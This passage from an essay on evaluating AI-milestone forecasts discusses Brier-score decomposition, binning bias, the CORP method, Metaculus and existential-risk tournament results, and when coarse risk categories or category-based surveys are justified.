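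+ V − 2C

V is the average within-bin variance of the forecasts, and C is the average within-bin covariance between forecasts and outcomes. C is positive when the higher forecasts in a bin tend to come true more often than the lower ones.

Hugo's Brier score is 0.183 and his uncertainty is 0.25, whichever bins the evaluator uses. Everything else changes:

| Bins | Calibration error | Discrimination | V − 2C | Calibration error expected from chance |
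|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −0.068 | 0.017 |
| Two | 0.003 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Five | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| Six (edges moved) | 0.101 | 0.150 | −0.018 | 0.089 |
| Ten | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.168 |

Moving the edges of the five bins makes Hugo's calibration error five times as large, although his forecasts and the verdicts on them are the same. His Brier score doesn't change because it is calculated without bins. Only dividing the score into calibration and discrimination depends on how the forecasts are grouped.

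The last column shows the average calibration error that Hugo would get if all his probabilities were exactly right. It isn't zero, because the success rate in each bin varies by chance, and squaring turns a deviation in either direction into apparent miscalibration. The bias grows with the number of bins, since each then holds fewer forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are evenly spread, k equal bins and n forecasts give an expected calibration error of about

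k / (6n)

With ten bins and 64 forecasts, the calibration error expected from chance alone is 0.026, the same as if every probability were 16 points off. Hugo's 0.101 with six bins is close to what chance would produce, though it looks terrible.

Stephenson and colleagues also found that calibration error and discrimination both rose as they used more bins. They suggest subtracting V − 2C from discrimination to make a combined measure, which in their data varied much less with the bins. This only partly solves the problem for small records, because the Brier score and the uncertainty don't depend on the bins, so any rise in calibration error from adding bins raises the combined measure by the same amount.

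In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) correct Murphy's split for the bias. A simple correction to the calibration error subtracts an estimate of the chance variation, fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1), from the squared gap in each bin. This requires at least two forecasts per bin and can produce impossible values. With two bins, Hugo's corrected calibration error is −0.0375, because his points happen to lie closer to the diagonal than is usual by chance.

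### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that chooses the bins automatically. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which assumes only that the chance of success does not fall as the forecast rises. The algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each one in its own group, so every group has a success rate of 0 or 1. Wherever a group has a higher success rate than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the rates never fall from one group to the next.

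In Hugo's record, AI reached the milestone forecast at 25% but missed those at 35% and 45%, so these three forecasts merge into a group with a success rate of 1/3. AI also reached the milestones at 55% and 65% but missed the one at 75%, so those three merge into a group with a rate of 2/3. The two lowest forecasts keep a rate of 0, and the two highest keep a rate of 1.

Replacing each forecast with its group's success rate improves Hugo's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.133. His miscalibration is therefore 0.049, and his discrimination is 0.25 − 0.133 = 0.117. His Brier score equals 0.25 plus miscalibration minus discrimination, with no extra terms, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. No other adjustment that preserves the order of the forecasts would give a better score on this record, under any proper scoring rule.

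The rain forecasts for Niamey show why the split is useful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a world-leading forecasting system, but its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always forecasting the base rate. Its discrimination was 0.044, better than the 0.032 and 0.030 of two rivals with better Brier scores, but its miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed this. A user with these results would do better to recalibrate the Centre's forecasts than to discard them.

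But CORP doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Given a single forecast of 70%, the algorithm changes it to 100% if the event happens and to 0% if it doesn't. The measured miscalibration is then 0.09 or 0.49, and it averages 0.21 even when 70% is the correct probability. To show how much apparent miscalibration chance could produce, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal. They assume that the forecasts are calibrated, simulate outcomes from them many times, and mark the range that contains 90% of the resulting curves. A curve well outside the band suggests real miscalibration. They warn that the simulation treats the cases as independent or at least interchangeable. The band will therefore usually be too narrow for AI milestones that tend to be reached or missed together.

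The method also needs fewer forecasts when forecasters use a small set of probabilities, such as multiples of 10%. Halving the error in the curve then takes about four times as many forecasts, compared with about eight times as many when nearly every forecast is a different number.

### Metaculus's early record on AI

An early review by Metaculus covered 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions about quantities or dates. The platform combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people with good records, and it pushes the result towards 0 or 100%. Lower scores are better in both columns:

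| | Brier score (64 questions) | Continuous score (88 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% for every yes-or-no question and an even spread over the allowed range for the others. The yes-or-no scores are based on 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, but all forecasts on the same question are compared with a single outcome, so the sample size for judging the crowd's calibration is 64 at most.

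A critic calculated a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions and called the forecasts "near chance". In response, Metaculus simulated the 64 outcomes, assuming that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and found that the score would be worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that it could not tell whether the crowd was well calibrated.

A rough model gives a similar result. If every forecast had been 25% or 75%, a calibrated crowd's expected score on 64 independent questions would be 0.1875, with a standard error of 0.027. The gap between the critic's 0.237 and the review's 0.207 is about one standard error. If the questions had instead been coin flips that the crowd knew nothing about, its expected score would have been 0.3125, more than three standard errors worse than its actual score. The crowd therefore probably knew something, though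 correlation between the questions weakens this conclusion.

The crowd may have known little more than that most proposed milestones don't happen on time. The review compares it with someone who always says 50%, but a forecaster who knew the base rate could do better than that. If only 29% of the questions resolved yes, saying 29% every time would have matched the crowd's score of 0.207. Comparing the crowd with the actual base rate would be a fairer test of skill.

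The result for quantities and dates is more secure. When Metaculus resampled the 88 questions, the crowd failed to beat the baseline in less than 0.1% of the resamples. But the baseline spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, so it is easy to beat if that range includes values that nobody considers plausible.

Many of the questions also concerned laws, company strategy or research funding, so neither score is purely a record on AI capabilities.

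The questions that settle first can also be a misleading sample. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyses forecasts with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. A question such as "Will AI do this by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes in 2026 but can't resolve no until the deadline. If an evaluator includes every question as soon as it has an answer, early successes will be overrepresented, and even calibrated forecasts will look too low. Evaluators can avoid this by including questions only once their deadlines have passed.

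### The existential risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on forecasts that 169 superforecasters and domain experts made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI.

The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On AI, though, the domain experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

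| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these numbers count against the forecasters depends on how closely the four results were linked. Suppose each percentage is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. If the results were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the experts. If the same progress drove all four, the chance could have been as high as that of the least likely result, about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The superforecasters' probabilities look too low either way, but the experts'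 might reflect a single, fairly ordinary surprise.

The four results also don't show that the experts understood AI better. On climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected, the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. A general tendency to expect faster change would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on climate, and there are too few questions to distinguish that tendency from real knowledge of either field.

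The typical participant also did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the four AI results, so an average over all 38 questions is a poor guide to anyone's accuracy on AI milestones.

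The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. But luck has a large effect on an accuracy score based on 38 questions, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

### Newer results from experts and bots

In the panel survey that the Forecasting Research Institute opened in April 2026, the median forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of the year were 3 hours from the public and about 3.5 hours from experts and superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and an increase of less than half an hour in the almost eight months left would make the other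 two too low as well. This fits the tournament's pattern of underestimating AI, but the question has only one outcome even though hundreds of people answered it, and that outcome depends on much the same progress as other AI results that year.

Sampling error also limits comparisons between human and AI forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 6 points in either direction. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by a statistically significant 20 points. The bots have clearly narrowed the gap since then, but the summer's results don't show which group is now ahead.

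## When coarse categories are justified

One argument for coarse categories is that AI forecasters have no reason to distinguish 70% from 60%, because few will ever have the 170 or so settled forecasts it takes to tell the two apart on their record. Supporters of categories have several other arguments, some much better than others.

### False precision

Friedman and colleagues quote an intelligence textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

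This argument assumes that readers take a number, but not a word, as a claim about how much the forecaster knows. The first assumption, about numbers, is plausible. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, interviewed 15 British clinicians about a tool that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm. Eleven preferred its percentages to labels such as "low risk", but the clinicians warned that relying too much on the number could displace clinical nuance. The second assumption, about words, is weaker, because "likely" means 55–80% in the official US guidelines, and readers who don't know that definition supply their own number.

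In answer to Lowenthal's question, 100 forecasts at 70% imply ten more events than 100 forecasts at 60%. The difference can also change a decision, because someone who would act at 65% would act on a 70% forecast but not on a 60% one.

A forecaster who knows little can say so and still give a probability. Suppose she thinks a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached if a rumour about a new training method is true and a 50% chance if it is false, and she gives the rumour an even chance of being true. Her probability is then 70%, which is enough for a decision about this milestone alone. She can also report the range from 50% to 90%, which tells readers how far her forecast would move if the rumour were settled. The word "likely" would convey neither the 70% nor the range. Readers also need the range to judge milestones together. If a second milestone depends on the rumour in the same way,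 and the two are otherwise independent, the chance that AI reaches both is (0.9² + 0.5²)/2 = 53%, compared with 49% if they were fully independent.

A track record, if the forecaster has one, serves the same purpose. A forecaster without one can say so too, and a round number such as 70% is then more sensible than 71.3%.

### Overconfidence

People tend to be too sure of their judgements, and rounding to coarse categories makes the most extreme ones less extreme. Friedman and colleagues mention a related worry that an analyst who has only said "likely" may choose too high a number when pressed for one.

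But rounding is a poor cure for overconfidence, because it moves some forecasts the wrong way. Suppose a scorer replaces every forecast between 80% and 100% with 90%. A forecast of 99% comes down, but a forecast of 81% goes up. Recalibration can pull both towards the middle. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to past results:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p′ is the adjusted one. If a is 0 and b is 0.6, a forecast of 99% becomes 94%, 81% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 56%. The order of the forecasts stays the same as long as b is positive.

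If those adjusted figures are the true frequencies, rounding to 90% improves the expected Brier score on the 99% forecasts by less than 0.001 and worsens it on the 81% forecasts by 0.027.

Metaculus used Platt scaling to recalibrate its AI bots' yes-or-no forecasts, and the method also improved their Brier scores on multiple-choice questions by 0.005. Metaculus's review also describes a language-model system whose score on 177 past questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after recalibration. This was better than the human crowd's 0.0952, but the crowd's forecasts had not been recalibrated.

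The same review contains some evidence in favour of a bin at each end of the scale. Some bot makers cap their forecasts (the clamping described earlier). Among the prizewinning bots of one tournament, 47% of the top 15 did this, compared with 29% of the lower half. The likely reason is that a bot sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news, and one such error at 99.9% can wipe out a season's gains. These groups are small, and the better bots also differed in other ways. But a cap is a reasonable precaution against blunders, and a bot can cap the forecast it submits while keeping the original.

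Rounding's one practical advantage is that it needs no past results. A forecaster with only a handful of settled forecasts can't estimate a and b reliably. Even then, someone who suspects overconfidence could choose a mild adjustment, such as b = 0.8, and keep the order of the forecasts. Both the adjustment and rounding would do harm if the suspicion were wrong.

### When everyone in a bin would act alike

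The best argument for coarse categories is that forecasts are meant to guide action. If every probability in a category leads to the same action, the person acting doesn't need a more exact number.

Suppose the milestone is that AI can break into a certain type of company network unaided. A firm can pay C to secure its network in advance. If it doesn't pay and AI reaches the milestone, it loses L. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, so the firm should act when

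p > C/L

Firm A would pay $2 million to avoid a loss of $10 million, so its threshold is 20%. Two bins, "below 20%" and "above 20%", tell it everything it needs. Firms B and C face the same loss, but securing their networks would cost $5 million and $0.5 million. The table shows each firm's average cost if the forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Firm | Threshold | No forecast | Two bins, cut at 20% | Full probabilities |
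|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $2.00m | $1.80m | $1.80m |
| B | 50% | $5.00m | $4.20m | $3.75m |
| C | 5% | $0.50m | $0.50m | $0.49m |

Firm B pays for security it doesn't need whenever the probability is between 20% and 50%, which costs it $450,000 on average. The bins don't help Firm C. Its threshold is 5% and the lower bin averages 10%, so it secures its network in either case. Even Firm A's savings depend on its security costs. If those costs halved, its threshold would fall to 10% and the bins would no longer save it anything.

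Foster and Hart explain that every decision of this kind generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the cost of the action that looked best given the forecast. Under Firm A's rule, the two bins score exactly as well as the full probabilities. Foster and Hart also prove that calibration error under such a rule equals the decision-maker's *regret*, meaning how much they would have saved by choosing the best action for each forecast value in hindsight. Firm B has no regret in this sense, because securing its network was the best response to "above 20%". A firm can therefore act on calibrated bins for years without regret and still pay $450,000 more each time than it would have with the probabilities.

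Coarse categories suit AI developers' safety thresholds well, at least inside the company. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that it thinks has more than a 10% chance of being able to help a novice build a weapon. The team deciding on the release needs only two categories. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to move once a release is at stake, which is an advantage over deciding case by case. But a regulator who wants safeguards at 2% can't use a report that says only "below threshold", nor can a hospital deciding whether to stock a treatment. And if the developer changes its categories, as OpenAI did with its risk levels in 2025, nobody can re-sort the old reports into the new ones.

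Medicine has the same problem, because patients want treatment at different levels of risk. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* discusses a score that predicts whether a cancer will return within five years. Its "intermediate" group includes risks from 10% to 25%. One patient in this group might want further treatment at a risk of 5%, and another only above 35%. The label is enough for both, because their thresholds lie outside the group's range. The first should accept treatment and the second should refuse it, whatever their exact risk within the group. But a patient with a threshold of 15% needs a more precise estimate, because the group includes risks both above and below that threshold.

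### Risk groups in practice

Even a well-chosen category fails if readers misunderstand its label. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) gave 309 American judges, magistrates and court and probation staff a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time. Only the boy's race and the risk label varied. Participants' average estimate of the chance that he would commit another crime within a year was 17% for "low", 37% for "moderate", 51% for "high" and only a few points more for "very high".

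The average estimates rose in the right order, but individual estimates ranged from 0% to 50% for "low" and from 0% to about 90% for the two highest labels combined. Participants interpreted the labels differently, and their own estimates seemed to matter more than the label. McPhee and colleagues found no direct relationship between the label and a participant's willingness to send the boy to a residential facility. People who gave higher estimates were more willing, by about 2 percentage points for every 10 points of estimated risk.

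The study probably makes labels look clearer than they are, because it excluded everyone who failed a check on the details of the case, and 123 people got the risk level itself wrong or skipped the question.

Tools also define the same word differently. FoVOx, which predicts violent reoffending by psychiatric patients within two years of discharge, labels any risk over 20% "high". When McPhee and colleagues asked their participants about violent crime by a generic young offender, "moderate" meant 25% on average and "high" meant 43%. The two groups of offenders aren't comparable, but someone who read a FoVOx report with those averages in mind would take a "high" risk of 21% to be about 43%.

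The FoVOx groups also don't separate patients very well. In *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*, the tool's estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, and three quarters of the patients it scored were "medium", which covers 5% to 20%. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* had incomplete information on 15 of its 84 patients, so the tool gave each of them a range instead of a single figure. Four of the ranges crossed a boundary between groups, and the researchers showed the clinician only the higher label. That may well be the right policy, but it assumes that missing a dangerous patient is worse than overrating a safe one.

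*The case against categorical risk estimates* objects to this because a cut between "medium" and "high" expresses a judgement about the relative costs of two kinds of error, and in a trial the jury should make that judgement, not the expert witness. The objection is strong when one person draws the cut and another makes the decision, but it does not apply to Firm A, which draws the cut for its own decisions.

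One remedy is to give the words fixed meanings. *Improving Our Risk Communication* proposes standard levels for one reoffending scale, and notes that practitioners overwhelmingly prefer categories but hardly agree on their boundaries. Fixed meanings would help McPhee's court staff, but not users whose thresholds differ. Another remedy is to use a separate cut-off for each decision. *The Classification of Violence Risk* describes a tool with one cut-off for high risk and another for low risk, which suits a hospital that would detain the high-risk group, discharge the low-risk group and look more closely at everyone in between.

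The simplest remedy is to give both the label and the number. Clinicians in *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)* typically used both, and one said the score showed big differences between people that a jump from "low" to "moderate" did not. But *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* points out that readers also misinterpret percentile ranks and reoffending rates, and the clinicians whom Ouaret Sorr and Ryland interviewed wanted guidance on which percentages should worry them.

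### Experts who will pick a category but not a number

Some experts refuse to give probabilities, so a survey that requires probabilities will lose those experts. Whether to use coarse categories instead depends on how much precision is worth giving up to keep them.

Suppose 12 experts are willing to give a numerical probability, and each one's error is independent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The squared error of their average is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033. If the survey instead offers five equal categories, each 20 points wide, rounding adds 0.2²/12 to each person's squared error. Thirteen experts using categories would then do as well as the original twelve, and twenty would reduce the squared error to 0.0022. Under these assumptions, categories are worth using if they attract at least two more people.

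Real experts share many of their errors because they read the same papers and watch the same models. Adding panellists doesn't reduce shared errors, so the gain from a larger panel would be smaller. A survey can also let each person choose between a number and a category, which keeps the experts who are reluctant to give numbers without rounding everyone else's forecasts.

A badly designed reward can also give forecasters a reason to choose a category that doesn't match their beliefs. Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, worked out when a payment based on the chosen answer and the eventual outcome can make honesty the best policy. For a yes-or-no milestone, this requires each answer to cover one unbroken range of probabilities.

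Each answer pays one amount if AI reaches the milestone and another if it doesn't, so its expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's probability. The forecaster picks the answer whose line is highest, and each line can be highest over only one continuous range of probabilities. A survey therefore can't reward honest answers to "Are you fairly sure, one way or the other?", because "yes" would cover low and high probabilities but not those in between. The survey has to split "yes" into "fairly sure it will happen" and "fairly sure it won't".

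Adding "toss-up" to those two answers makes a workable question. If the organizers want people to say "toss-up" when their probability is between 30% and 70%, they can give 1 point for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one and 0.7 for "toss-up". Someone who puts the probability at 80% expects 0.8 points from predicting and should predict, while someone who puts it at 60% expects only 0.6 and should say "toss-up". Giving half a point for "toss-up" would be a mistake, because nobody could then expect to gain by saying it.

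*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states the condition in a form that also covers more than two outcomes. The categories must form a *power diagram*. Each category has a point and a weight, and contains the beliefs whose squared distance to that point, minus the weight, is smaller than for any other category.

The Brier score has this form, with the category's label as the point. If all the weights are zero, a forecaster does best by choosing the nearest label, even when it belongs to the wrong category. The seven official intelligence terms have this flaw when scored by their midpoints. An analyst who believes 43% should say "unlikely" (20–45%), but 43% is closer to the midpoint of "roughly even chance" (50%) than to the midpoint of "unlikely" (32.5%). Moving the boundary back to 45% would require reducing the penalty for "unlikely" by about 0.013 relative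 to "roughly even chance", and the other terms need their own adjustments.

No payment rule can reward people for honestly reporting "a range that has a 90% chance of containing the result", because many ranges fit that description. A rule can reward honest answers only if the question has just one right answer for almost every belief. Asking for the shortest range with a 90% chance doesn't solve the problem. A survey can instead ask for two specific quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles.

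The same work analyses a scheme that Shah and Zhou proposed for paying online workers, who may skip any question. Skipping leaves the payment unchanged, a right answer multiplies it by 1/T, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Workers should therefore answer only when their confidence exceeds the threshold T. No other scheme creates this incentive and also pays nothing to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong.

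It would be a bad way to pay AI forecasters, though, because it relies on the questions being independent. With ten questions, a maximum payment of $100 and a T of 70%, a forecaster who skips every question collects $2.82. If the forecaster is 60% sure of each answer and the questions are independent, answering all ten has an expected payment of only $0.60, so it is better to skip them. But if the milestones are so closely linked that the answers will be all right or all wrong, the expected payment is $60, and the forecaster should answer everything. Awarding points separately for each question, as in the "toss-up" example, avoids this problem.

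### Milestones that graders can't agree on

When graders disagree, as they did about Kurzweil's predictions, a precise score depends partly on who does the grading. Over a long list of disputed milestones, a lenient grader will favour the forecaster who gave higher probabilities. Two forecasters who both said "likely" every time would tie under any grader, but their scores would depend on the grader just as much.

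The real remedy is a clearer question. "AI matches students' 72.4% on OSWorld" leaves less to argue about than "AI can use a computer as well as a student", though whether AI had reached even that milestone depended on which version of the result one used. However, the clearer question may also be narrower. If AI passes the test and still can't do a student's office work, everyone will agree on the verdict, but it won't answer the question most people had.

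When the broad question is what matters, organizers can average the verdicts of several graders. If each grader has a 60% chance of saying yes, the average of 25 independent verdicts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Forecasters need to know in advance that they are predicting the share of graders who will say yes. Averaging can't remove a misreading that all the graders share.

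Coarse grades take the least effort and make graders agree more often, but much of the extra agreement can come from chance. The two FoVOx studies also compared the tool's categories with clinicians' own ratings. In one study, which used three categories, the two agreed on 49% of patients. In the Chinese study, where the table separates only "low" from everything else, they agreed on 73%, but chance alone would have produced 66% agreement because most patients weren't low-risk. On a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first study scored 0.20 and the second 0.21. The comparison is rough because the patients and clinicians were different, but it gives no sign that using fewer categories increased agreement beyond chance.

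A coarse grade is the right choice when the evidence doesn't support a finer one. If graders agree on clear successes and clear failures but argue about the cases in between, a middle grade is an honest way to record their disagreement, provided its scoring rule is public before anyone forecasts.

### Recording and reporting

Most of these arguments concern what to show readers or how to act, and they don't require anyone to discard the original number. A scorekeeper who has stored 0.72 can publish "likely" today and still switch to different categories next year or give Firm B the probability it needs, neither of which is possible if only "likely" was stored. The same is true of storing a benchmark score rather than only the verdict based on it. Since keeping the extra digits takes almost no effort, the sensible default is to record the most precise answer the forecaster can honestly give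 and report it in whatever form suits the reader.

A record should also include the exact wording of the milestone, the date of the forecast and the rule for partial successes, or nobody will know later what the stored 0.72 referred to.

This advice fails when people change their answers because they will be recorded. An employee of an AI company who privately puts the chance of a dangerous failure at 30% may not want that figure on file, where a court or a journalist could find it. An honest answer of "more than 10%" is more informative than a 5% chosen to avoid legal trouble. Anonymous surveys reduce the problem, but in a small field a few detailed answers may identify someone.

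A coarse category is also justified when the forecaster chooses it before giving a number. Some people think "likely", are told to fill in a box, and type 75. Storing the 75 does little harm in itself, but a later analyst may treat it as a considered judgement and read meaning into its difference from someone else's 70. The record should therefore show that the person chose "likely" and added the figure on request.
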